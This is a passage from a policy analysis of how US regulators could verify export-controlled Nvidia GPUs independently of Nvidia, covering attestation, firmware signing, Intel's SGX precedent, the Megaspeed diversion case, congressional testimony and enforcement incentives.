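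To check the chips, an outsider needs design documents and source code, most of which Nvidia keeps private. Gu and colleagues added their own code to the public parts of Nvidia's driver, intercepted messages between the software and the chip, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They still couldn't settle which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk named one and the patents named the other. They argue that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are in the trusted part of the chip, but a regulator would presumably want to know which one signs the report. A laboratory could read the private documents under a confidentiality agreement, as laboratories that certify smart cards do.

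Nvidia also tends to hear about flaws first. Gu and colleagues found, for example, that an attacker who controls the server might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands to the GPU, even though the commands are encrypted. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team, which is normal practice and gives the maker time to prepare a fix. Meanwhile, an outside verifier that doesn't know about a flaw keeps approving chips that have it. A contract could require Nvidia to warn the verifier as soon as it receives a report.

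Giving BIS a copy of Nvidia's firmware signing key is the one kind of sharing that would make things worse. Each could then sign firmware without the other's agreement, and a thief could steal the key from either one.

### What an outsider can do today

BIS could already do most of the checks on the Malaysian GPUs itself if the operator sent it the chips' signed measurements. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its command-line tool lists options that let the checker read evidence from a file, apply its own rules for what passes, and choose which servers supply the reference values and revocation data.

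Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the local verifier's two remaining calls to Nvidia. BIS could easily avoid the call for reference values by keeping its own copies, and Nvidia's *Attestation SDK C++* has a setting for storing them in a local file system. The other call is harder to avoid.

Checking for revocation is harder, because a certificate may have been revoked since the last check. In Nvidia's sample reply, a certificate's status is valid for one day. To keep the statuses current, BIS would have to ask about each of the 8,000 GPUs every day.

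For sites that cannot make these calls, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it, according to Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, and Nvidia's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* shows that subscribers can also download a bundle of source code. The stored data still needs updating, because a verifier cannot tell on its own that Nvidia has revoked a certificate. In a single table, Nvidia's *Integration Options* describes ordinary local verification as having "zero network dependencies after setup" but rates its network dependency as "medium". The "medium" rating fits the rest of the documentation better.

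Each request also gives Nvidia information. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the reference-value service warns that Nvidia collects IP addresses and the unique identities of GPUs. If BIS suspected that Nvidia was being lenient with the Malaysian company and rechecked the company's chips, Nvidia could probably see which ones BIS was checking. BIS could avoid naming any chips by downloading a complete list of revoked certificates instead. A certificate in the IETF example gives the address of such a list, so Nvidia seems to publish these lists for at least one product.

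Other obstacles are contractual. Nvidia's terms limit the free services to internal testing, development and research, and prohibit using the output to develop competing products without permission (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia also announced that, from August 15, 2025, it would slow requests made without an access key. A regulator would therefore need a commercial agreement or a law requiring Nvidia to supply the data.

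BIS could also use Intel's attestation service, which, unlike Fleet Intelligence, can check H100s. It can check up to eight GPUs per request, so 1,000 requests would cover the Malaysian data center. But Intel's service normally relies on Nvidia's result, and Intel (2026) warns that it returns an error if Nvidia's service is unavailable. Intel's optional local verifier avoids that problem but needs the same data from Nvidia as Nvidia's own local verifier.

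Some methods don't need Nvidia's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a preprint, describes a way to identify a GPU by small differences in its memory response times. A person renting a consumer card could run the test without special privileges. To use it on 8,000 data-center GPUs, someone would presumably have to record each chip's timing before shipment. The test would not show what firmware a chip was running.

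People can also supply evidence. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence work among six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI. These need less preparation than the technical methods, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. For example, an engineer who helped load 500 GPUs onto a truck would provide better evidence that they had left than any attestation.

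### How Intel gave up the same roles

Intel has faced a similar dispute. In 2015, it began selling processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a program create an "enclave", a protected area that even the computer's operating system cannot read. At first, Intel had two of the powers that licensing proposals might give Nvidia. It ran the attestation service that confirmed an enclave was genuine, and it decided which enclaves could start, known as launch control.

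Some Linux developers objected strongly to launch control, arguing that it was a licensing scheme that added nothing to SGX's basic security and that Linux should not support processors that accepted only Intel's approval. But there was a case for having some gatekeeper. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Attacking the Intel Secure Enclave*, which discusses research on malware hidden inside enclaves, notes that Intel had assumed enclaves would run only trustworthy code. That assumption is harder to defend if anyone can launch an enclave.

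Researchers also criticized Intel's limited disclosure and SGX's incomplete protection. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) used patents to fill gaps in Intel's documentation, much as Gu and colleagues later did with Nvidia's. *Secure Processors Part I* (Costan, Lebedev and Devadas) called SGX's threat model, the set of attacks it was designed to resist, "complex but insufficient".

In December 2018, Intel opened both roles to others. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), large companies and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation services. Intel released the software for doing so, along with "flexible launch control", which let a computer's owner decide which enclaves could start. Intel's *Orientation Guide*, published the next year, gives four reasons for checking without Intel's service:

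- Some networks cannot reach the internet while they are running.
- Some organizations do not want to outsource decisions about trust.
- Some distributed systems should not rely on a single point of verification.
- Some users have requirements that conflict with the privacy features of Intel's original scheme.

The first two reasons would also apply to export enforcement, where a data center may be isolated or a regulator may doubt Nvidia's neutrality. *Formal Foundations for Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives* (Sardar, Faqeh and Fetzer, 2020) adds that the new scheme improved performance.

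The change took years to complete, partly because it needed processors with the new launch feature, which Intel initially supported on only one line of server chips. Intel's support pages explain that its original service did not work with third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, so users had to check those chips' attestations with the new tools. Intel closed the original service on April 2, 2025, about a decade after introducing SGX.

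Third parties still depend on Intel, which signs and publishes the certificates, revocation lists and platform data they use. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a data-analysis product that uses SGX, explains that only Intel knows the top-level private keys. Intel also knows a secret built into each processor, from which the processor derives the key behind its attestations. Somebody with Intel's records could therefore, in principle, imitate a genuine processor.

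Intel's example suggests that a chipmaker can let others handle both verification and licensing without seriously harming its product. But Intel gave launch control to the computer's owner, and in export enforcement the owner is the suspect. BIS would need a chip that stored the license issuer's key where the owner could not replace it. Intel was also responding to its customers, and a Malaysian data center has little reason to ask Nvidia to let BIS check its GPUs, so pressure for a similar change at Nvidia would probably have to come from Congress.

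### Nvidia's firmware could override an outside decision

Even if BIS ran its own verifier and issued its own licenses, Nvidia could defeat both with its firmware signing key. It could sign firmware that leaves out the license check. If Nvidia can also update the code that writes the attestation report, it could sign firmware that puts false measurements in the report.

An outside verifier could catch the simpler versions of this. As long as the measuring code is accurate, new firmware produces a new fingerprint. BIS could keep its own list of approved fingerprints and fail any other fingerprint, even one Nvidia listed as correct. This is cheap, and BIS could do it now. But it would not catch firmware that reported an approved version's fingerprint, and, like revocation, it would not affect GPUs already in Shenzhen.

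Nvidia has no obvious reason to release such firmware deliberately and would risk serious penalties if it did. But it can sign the wrong software by accident, as it did with its 2021 mining driver, and a dishonest employee might sign such firmware on purpose.

### Five remedies

| Remedy | Would it work on chips already sold? | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countersigned updates | Not in a way that binds Nvidia | Slower security fixes | Signing methods exist, but the chips need new start-up code |
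| Reproducible builds | Yes | Engineering work and access to source code | Established in open-source software |
| Source-code escrow | Yes | Risk of leaking trade secrets | Ordinary commercial practice |
| Inspection of sampled chips | Yes | Laboratory time and destroyed chips | Functional tests are possible now; matching silicon to designs is still research |
| Separate security modules | Some designs | New equipment, and a second supplier to trust | Probably several years for the strongest designs |

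With countersigned updates, a chip would refuse firmware unless both Nvidia and an outside body had signed it. Several governments could share the second signature through threshold signing. Even a countersigner that never read the code would be useful, because someone outside Nvidia would have a copy of every version the company released.

Today's GPUs accept firmware signed by Nvidia alone, and the code that checks the signature is probably fixed in the chip. Nvidia could release firmware that required a second signature on later updates, but the chip would still accept a replacement without that rule if Nvidia signed it. A rule that Nvidia couldn't remove therefore needs new chips. It would also delay repairs. If the outside body providing the second signature took two weeks to approve a fix for a serious flaw, all 8,000 GPUs would stay exposed in the meantime. An emergency exception would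 help, but Nvidia could misuse it to avoid review.

To know what it is signing, a countersigner needs the source code and a way to confirm that it matches the finished firmware. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, apart from the signature. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked toward reproducible builds for more than a decade. Nvidia could let a laboratory compile its firmware in a secure room and compare the fingerprints with the published reference values. This check would cover the GPUs already in Malaysia. The laboratory would still have to search a large body of code for harmful functions, and skilled reviewers could miss a well-hidden one.

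Source-code escrow, in which a third party stores the code and releases it under agreed conditions, is a weaker remedy. Companies mainly use it in case a supplier goes out of business. If Nvidia stopped supporting an old GPU, whoever received the code could write a fix but could not install it without the signing key. Escrow would be more useful to investigators who suspected an override, because they could compile the deposited code and compare it with the firmware on a seized chip.

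Inspectors could also check randomly chosen chips for unauthorized hardware changes. Comparing a scanned chip with its design files is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Opening a modern GPU is also difficult. Gu and colleagues warn that trying to probe its internal connections is likely to destroy it.

The cost of inspection depends on how many chips someone has altered. If 500 of the 8,000 were altered, inspecting 47 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Inspection destroys the chips, so at $25,000 each, this would cost about $1.2 million. If only eight were altered, inspectors would need to open about 2,500 chips for the same chance, at a cost of $62.5 million. If Nvidia had built a function into every chip, the first one opened would contain it, but inspectors might not recognize it.

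None of this would reveal what firmware Nvidia might release next month. For operating licenses, testing each firmware version on a few sampled GPUs may be more useful, and it would be cheaper and damage no hardware.

The most thorough remedy is to put the control in a separate device, so that the GPU's firmware no longer has final control. The flexHEG's guarantee processor is the most ambitious version. Baker and colleagues also describe devices that would intercept data between chips, and sensors that would measure things like power use. Operators could add some of these to existing data centers, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could probably get around both kinds of device until research makes substantial progress.

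If the Malaysian company claimed that its 500 silent GPUs were switched off in an isolated hall, a power meter could test the claim without Nvidia's keys. But the meter would stay behind if the GPUs went to Shenzhen. To stop diverted chips, the module would have to be attached so firmly that removing it disabled the GPU, which probably means Nvidia would have to help design it. The module would also have its own firmware and signing key, which would add a second company to trust, but if the two companies were independent, neither could override a license alone.

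### Which dependence could end, and when

BIS could stop relying on Nvidia's verdicts now if it had its own verifier, copies of the reference values, daily revocation data, and a list of the chips Nvidia has sold. Under a contract or a statute, Nvidia could supply the data, access to its source code, and early warning of flaws, though it would probably resist sharing the code.

Ending Nvidia's power to override a license would require new hardware, either chips that require a second signature from the moment they start or a module that the owner cannot remove. GPUs sold before that hardware is available would need only Nvidia's signature for as long as they ran, so a law passed in 2027 would have little effect on this problem for years.

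Outside checkers may always depend on Nvidia to some extent. Nvidia will probably always understand its chips better than an outside laboratory does, and it will usually hear about flaws first. It also controls how each chip gets its device key. Observers at the factory could make it harder for anyone to keep a copy of the key, but they could not prove that no copy exists.

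## Would a chipmaker enforce rules against its largest customers?

Nvidia's knowledge of its own chips helps enforcement only if the company will act on it against a paying customer, and its finances give it reasons to hesitate. One well-documented case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, but accounts differ on when, and Nvidia's chief executive continued to say publicly afterwards that Nvidia's checks had found nothing.

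### What Nvidia gives up by refusing a sale

Two unnamed customers accounted for 39 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. These were direct customers, a category that includes server manufacturers and distributors, so the figure doesn't show who ended up with the chips. Nvidia's finance chief said at the time that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-center revenue. Figures for the latest quarter are late because Nvidia delayed its quarterly filings in December 2026 after finding "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

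Nvidia's gross margin was 75 percent in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, which means it kept $75 of every $100 in sales after paying to make the products. Its research and administration costs hardly change when it makes one more sale, so the gross margin is a fair estimate of what it loses by refusing one.

Nvidia has also invested in some of the companies that buy its chips. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) describes Nvidia as providing "extensive financing" to other technology companies. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, an American neocloud, and agreed in 2025 to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under a contract initially worth $6.3 billion. That year it also announced a £500 million investment in Nscale, a British neocloud. If Nvidia cut off a company like Nscale, it would lose sales and reduce the value of its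 stake in that company.

The very largest buyers, the big American cloud companies, are probably a small risk, because they have little reason to smuggle GPUs and a lot to lose. Diversion is more likely at overseas neoclouds and shell companies, and Nvidia could do without any one of those. Enforcing rules against server manufacturers would be harder, because Nvidia depends on a few of them to reach its other customers.

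### When would a fine deter a doubtful sale?

Suppose Nvidia can sell chips worth *V* to a buyer it has doubts about, earning *mV* at a margin of *m*. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, or roughly $375,000 if that is more. If *p* is the chance that Nvidia has to pay twice the value, the expected fine is 2*pV*, so the sale loses money on average only if *p* is greater than *m*/2.

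At a 75 percent margin, the fine alone deters Nvidia only if the company thinks its chance of paying is above 37.5 percent. The real chance is probably much lower, given how few smuggling schemes have been documented.

The threshold falls if Nvidia can sell the same chips to somebody else. If the chance of that is *q*, refusing the doubtful buyer costs only *m*(1 − *q*)*V* on average, so the threshold becomes *m*(1 − *q*)/2. In the shortage of 2023 and 2024, buyers waited months for GPUs, so *q* must have been close to one. A chipmaker loses little by being strict at such times. Turning customers away would be much harder if demand fell, as investors who worry about an AI bubble expect.

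BIS also doesn't always impose the maximum penalty. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The fine was roughly 27 percent of the value of the sales and, according to BIS, more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on them. Nvidia's margins are much higher, so a fine of the same percentage would take only about a third of its gross profit on the sales. BIS was harsher in February 2026, when Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments worth about $126 million.

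| Size of the fine | No other buyer | 50% chance of another buyer | 90% chance of another buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the value of the sale | 37.5% | 18.75% | 3.75% |
| 27% of the value of the sale | Never enough | Never enough | About 28% |

*The chance of being fined above which a doubtful sale stops being profitable, at a 75 percent margin.*

The incentives are worse once the chips are installed and Nvidia has to report what has happened to them. Suppose the Malaysian company, 500 of whose GPUs are not responding, wants to order another 8,000 at $25,000 each. Nvidia would make $150 million on the $200 million order. If BIS based its fine only on the 500 missing chips, which cost $12.5 million, it could fine Nvidia at most $25 million. Even if that fine were certain, Nvidia would make more money by reporting the company only if it had a better than five in six chance of selling the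 new chips to someone else.

If prosecutors could show that Nvidia knew diversion was likely when it shipped the second order, BIS could base a fine on that order too, up to $400 million. So Nvidia's cheapest course would be to take the order and avoid looking too closely into the 500 GPUs. This kind of under-enforcement, a failure to look for or report violations that the company could have found, could happen without anyone at Nvidia knowingly breaking a rule.

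### What the model leaves out

The model counts only civil fines, but export law has heavier penalties. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Justice Department announced a $2.5 billion smuggling case in March 2026, which would be the largest export control violation in US history, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026). That month it indicted two employees of Super Micro and a contractor. The threat of prison may well deter a sales manager more than a fine that shareholders pay. But prosecutors have to prove intent, which is difficult if the manager never asked where the chips went. The Justice Department has also sent Nvidia subpoenas, though a person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not view the company as a target, KIOS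 reported.

BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would cost Nvidia far more than any fine. The government seems very unlikely to do this to the country's most important chip designer. In 2018, it barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, but lifted the ban after about three months.

The political consequences have been more serious. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied successfully against a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on its chips. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three tougher measures into the defense bill. Eastland reported that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia has also stopped selling H200s to China under license.

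The backlash came two years after officials first visited Megaspeed, and only after newspapers had revealed an embarrassing conflict of interest. If Nvidia had expected it in 2024, the company would have had good reason to drop any customer it doubted, but a sales team deciding whether to take an order can't put much weight on a risk like that.

### How much did Megaspeed buy?

Megaspeed, formerly 7Road International, split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and took its present name that March. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Even without attestation, it looks odd for a company with no revenue to buy thousands of GPUs. But other neoclouds have also grown very fast on borrowed money and customers' deposits.

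Published estimates of Megaspeed's purchases range from about $2 billion to $13.3 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Nvidia products acquired by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary | From 2023 |
| At least $4.6 billion | Imports of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs | 2023 to November 2025 |
| $13.3 billion | Equipment orders, customer deposits, data-center agreements and loans | Dates vary by document |

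The lowest figure comes from The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025. The article also reported that most of the chips reached Megaspeed through the American branch of a Chinese company, not directly from Nvidia. The $4.6 billion figure comes from trade records that Bloomberg examined, as summarized on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. MEXC is a weak source, but the figure works out to about $34,000 per GPU, a believable price for hardware that includes servers.

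The $13.3 billion comes instead from records of Megaspeed's dealings with its own customers, which Business Today describes in *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*. The largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system and both were amendments to the same agreement, so they may partly cover the same machines. Some of the systems may also never have arrived.

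The $4.6 billion is therefore the better estimate of what Megaspeed received, at least up to November 2025. Nvidia's revenue over roughly the same period was about $340 billion. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, but accounted for less than 1.5 percent of its sales. Nvidia could have dropped Megaspeed without losing much revenue, so the case is a fairly easy test of its willingness to enforce the rules.

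### What Nvidia's checks found

In September 2024, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. Officials worried that somebody might be planning to ship it elsewhere after the inspection. They had no conclusive evidence that any chips had gone to China, but they shared their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. These details come from an Arabic summary of the Times investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.

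Nvidia made its own visits and said it found no evidence of diversion. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Nvidia also denied that Megaspeed had ties to China when the Times published its investigation. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centers seemed able to hold. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its services were permitted cloud activity, MEXC reported.

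That reply addresses only one of two suspicions. Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba. Chinese companies could often rent it legally before the November 2026 rule, but moving the chips to China was illegal. Evidence that Alibaba was using Megaspeed's GPUs remotely would, if anything, suggest that they were still in Southeast Asia.

By then, Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Huang said Nvidia grew concerned while inspecting Megaspeed's sites because Megaspeed seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's staff examine certain boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

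Mollman dates the decision to June 2025. But Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told House investigators that he directed the company in October 2025 to block the sales, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Both could be right if Nvidia informally stopped selling in June and made the block official later.

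If Nvidia dropped its largest customer in the region in June, it did so based on its own inspections, before the press had taken much interest. That would be real evidence that a chipmaker can police its customers. If it acted in October, it did so in the same month as the Times investigation and the opening of a police inquiry in Singapore, and it may mainly have been protecting itself. Either way, at least nine months had passed since the BIS visit. Nvidia could settle the date by publishing the order and its dates.

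It is also unclear how well the block worked. Teter said that since November Nvidia had blocked sales to companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive, but indicated that it may not have told the server manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. If they didn't know, a supplier in Taiwan or Singapore could fill an order that Nvidia had refused in California.

### The investigations

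Singapore's police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of local law. Malaysia is looking into Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which did not need a permit to import AI chips but has needed one to re-export them since July 2025. The trade ministry never gave it a re-export permit and is working with customs officers to find out whether any chips left the country anyway, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

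The US government put Megaspeed and Apex on a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, and opened a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Blackwell chips had turned up that month at a Shanghai data center linked to the former Megaspeed executive, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable export rules. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. No court has ruled on any of this, and the records covering $13.3 billion don't show that hardware went to China. The chips in Shanghai are more worrying, but to prove a connection, investigators would have to trace their serial numbers back to Megaspeed's purchases. Nvidia should be able to help trace them.

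### Three days of testimony

Huang answered questions from two House committees on December 1, 2026. In his written statement, he said that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge". He told the committees that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence of smuggling. KPBS reported that he also said he had learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and that he didn't know why. Two days later he gave the Senate a reason, which he may have learned by asking his staff in between.

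Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted, without specifically saying they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). In the Senate two days later, Huang admitted that smugglers were taking Nvidia's own chips to China, but said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

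This was a large change from Jensen Huang's earlier statements. On November 20, 2025, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". In late October 2026, he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs. Both quotations are in CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

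The first of these statements came after Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed, whichever date for the block is correct. It could have been literally true, since failing to see inside a box is not the same as finding diversion, but anyone who heard it would have assumed that the inspections had gone well. The claim to have counted every GPU is harder to reconcile with boxes that a customer didn't want inspected, unless Nvidia later looked inside them. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about diversion. He replied, "It was not a lie", saying that he had believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

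Dan Traficonte, who studies technology competition with China at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia could have done everything in its power to track the chips and still have been fooled by a sophisticated customer. This is plausible, but it would mean that Nvidia's assurances were much less reliable than they sounded.

Teter's testimony on December 2 revealed more about how the company handled doubtful cases. The only detailed account so far is a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, which has criticized Nvidia and presumably picked the most damaging parts. According to that summary, Teter said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips is only 0.6 percent of a data center with 8,000 GPUs, and broken or misplaced equipment could explain their absence. But a smuggler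 who learned of such a tolerance could take 50 chips from each of many sites.

Teter also said that Nvidia executives met Megaspeed's representatives in 2025 to discuss Singapore's investigation, and that he understood the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He asked BIS enforcement officials about their own inquiry, and they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. A company that is supposed to report suspicious customers to BIS shouldn't ask BIS questions that could help one of them, even though a supplier may have innocent reasons for wanting to know whether a customer is in trouble.

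In another episode, a senior BIS official sent Teter draft security conditions for H200 sales to China. Teter showed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and, at the official's request, presented the companies' position to US agencies. The regulator was willing in this case to let Nvidia speak for its customers, so giving BIS the final decision would not by itself remove those customers' influence.

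Huang also had a conflict of interest. He had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive from late 2024 to early 2026, which he did not volunteer to Nvidia's board, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Both possible dates for the decision to stop selling to Megaspeed fall within that period. Huang testified that the executive never lobbied him on export controls, and Nvidia's decision to cut Megaspeed off suggests that she did not control the outcome. Still, Teter said one "must consider the possibility" that Huang wanted him to contact the government about Megaspeed as a favor to her. Nvidia is separately investigating a former executive's relationship with an executive at Super Micro, KPBS reported.

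### Auditors in Gujarat

The Megaspeed case is a single, unusual example. There is much better evidence on what happens when checkers depend financially on the companies they check, though it comes from a very different industry.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 factories over two years, and assigned about half at random to the new system. It changed several things at once:

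- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that at least some were deliberate. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

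The experiment is strong evidence that checkers who depend on their customers will report what those customers want. It also shows that regulators can fix much of the problem without finding more honest checkers, since the auditors came from the same local industry under both systems. The researchers changed several things together, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed.

Gujarat had many auditing firms, so the researchers could assign one at random, but no other firm can do everything Nvidia does for its own chips. A central fund wouldn't help much either. An auditor earned only its fee from a factory, whereas Nvidia earns money from the Malaysian company by selling it GPUs, and no public fund is going to replace a $150 million profit. BIS could still use both ideas for physical inspections by choosing the inspection firm itself and paying it from a levy on all exporters.

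Nvidia is also less dependent on each customer than the auditors were. A factory in Gujarat could easily replace an honest auditor with a more obliging one, but a neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's questions has far fewer alternative suppliers, especially during a shortage. Nvidia is therefore less likely to falsify results on the scale seen in Gujarat.

Repeating the measurements is the part of the Gujarat approach that transfers best to AI chips. It works whether the first checker is a small laboratory or the world's most valuable chipmaker, as long as someone else can measure again. In Gujarat, an engineer could put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later, but GPUs can be moved, so BIS would have to make its second check soon after Nvidia's.

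### Strict with some customers

An enforcer that depends on sales may also be too strict with customers it doesn't want to please. If 50 GPUs stop reporting at a loyal buyer, Nvidia could blame a broken network switch. It could suspend shipments over the same problem at a buyer that had just ordered chips from AMD, its main American GPU competitor. Each decision might look reasonable on its own. When supply is short, Nvidia would lose little by punishing an honest company, just as it would lose little by refusing a smuggler, because somebody else would take the chips.

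Some customers already feared retaliation from Nvidia when it had no enforcement role. In 2024, Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that buyers worried Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to competitors. Nvidia has said that it allocates its chips fairly. Ross was not a neutral source, since he ran a competitor, and he has since joined Nvidia. But a buyer with such fears would have more to worry about if Nvidia could also report it to the US government.

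Nvidia's investments create a similar problem. Its Fleet Intelligence requirement covers only neoclouds based outside the United States, so it burdens CoreWeave's foreign competitors but not CoreWeave, in which Nvidia has invested. Export control is a sufficient reason to limit the requirement this way, and nothing suggests that Nvidia considered its investment. The conflict of interest would be greater if Nvidia had to decide how long to wait before reporting silent chips at Nscale, which it partly owns, and at one of Nscale's rivals.

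Under-enforcement and selective enforcement need somewhat different remedies. Heavier fines for missing violations would make Nvidia look harder for them, but would also give it a better excuse to suspend customers it disliked. Customers therefore need a right to appeal to BIS and a rule requiring Nvidia to apply the same deadlines to everyone.

### Checking the checker

Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Senator Tim Scott asking whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Random re-checks look like the most useful of several ways to oversee Nvidia as a verifier.

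Suppose Nvidia reports that all 8,000 GPUs in the Malaysian data center are present when 500 are gone. As with altered chips, a BIS inspector who checked for 47 of them, chosen at random, would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If BIS visited one site in 20 each year, the annual chance of catching a false report would be a little under 5 percent. By the model above, that chance would be enough to deter Nvidia if it had a 90 percent chance of finding another buyer and expected the maximum fine. If the chance of finding another buyer were only 50 percent, BIS would have to visit about one site in five each year to deter it.

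Random visits are a poor way to search for smugglers, so they shouldn't replace BIS's visits to suspicious sites. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and her colleagues arranged many additional inspections of factories chosen largely at random. Pollution barely fell, because the regulator usually punished only extreme polluters and its officials were already fairly good at finding those. Random visits are still a good way to find out whether Nvidia's reports are honest.

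BIS could also plant test cases. With the help of a cooperative data center, it could take 50 GPUs offline without telling Nvidia, have the operator give vague answers, and see whether Nvidia reported them before the deadline. If Nvidia ignored one case in five, 14 tests would have about a 96 percent chance of exposing it at least once. The US Government Accountability Office has used similar deception, reporting in 2009 that its investigators had bought sensitive military and dual-use equipment from American suppliers through a fake company. But Nvidia might be more lenient with large customers than with small ones, so some large customers would have to agree to take part. They might refuse, since a test could damage their relationship with Nvidia.

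Published statistics could expose favoritism at BIS, and they would also help with both kinds of abuse at Nvidia. Nvidia could break down its figures on silent chips and referrals to BIS by size of customer. If it referred small customers after 20 days and large ones after 80, outsiders would at least know what to ask about. Large operators may have better engineers who answer faster, so a gap in the other direction would not prove favoritism toward small ones. To detect punishment of AMD's customers, BIS would need confidential data on each company's other suppliers, which Nvidia shouldn't be the one to collect.

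Liability needs more careful design so that it doesn't reward Nvidia for not knowing. Congress could require Nvidia to report silent chips within 30 days and make a late report a violation, whether or not Nvidia suspected smuggling. The fine could depend on everything Nvidia had sold to that customer since the deadline. In the Malaysian example, the $200 million order would then count toward the fine, so taking it and keeping quiet would no longer be the cheapest option. A company that reported on time should be safe from penalties even if the chips later turned up in Shenzhen, because otherwise it would have little reason to report bad news.

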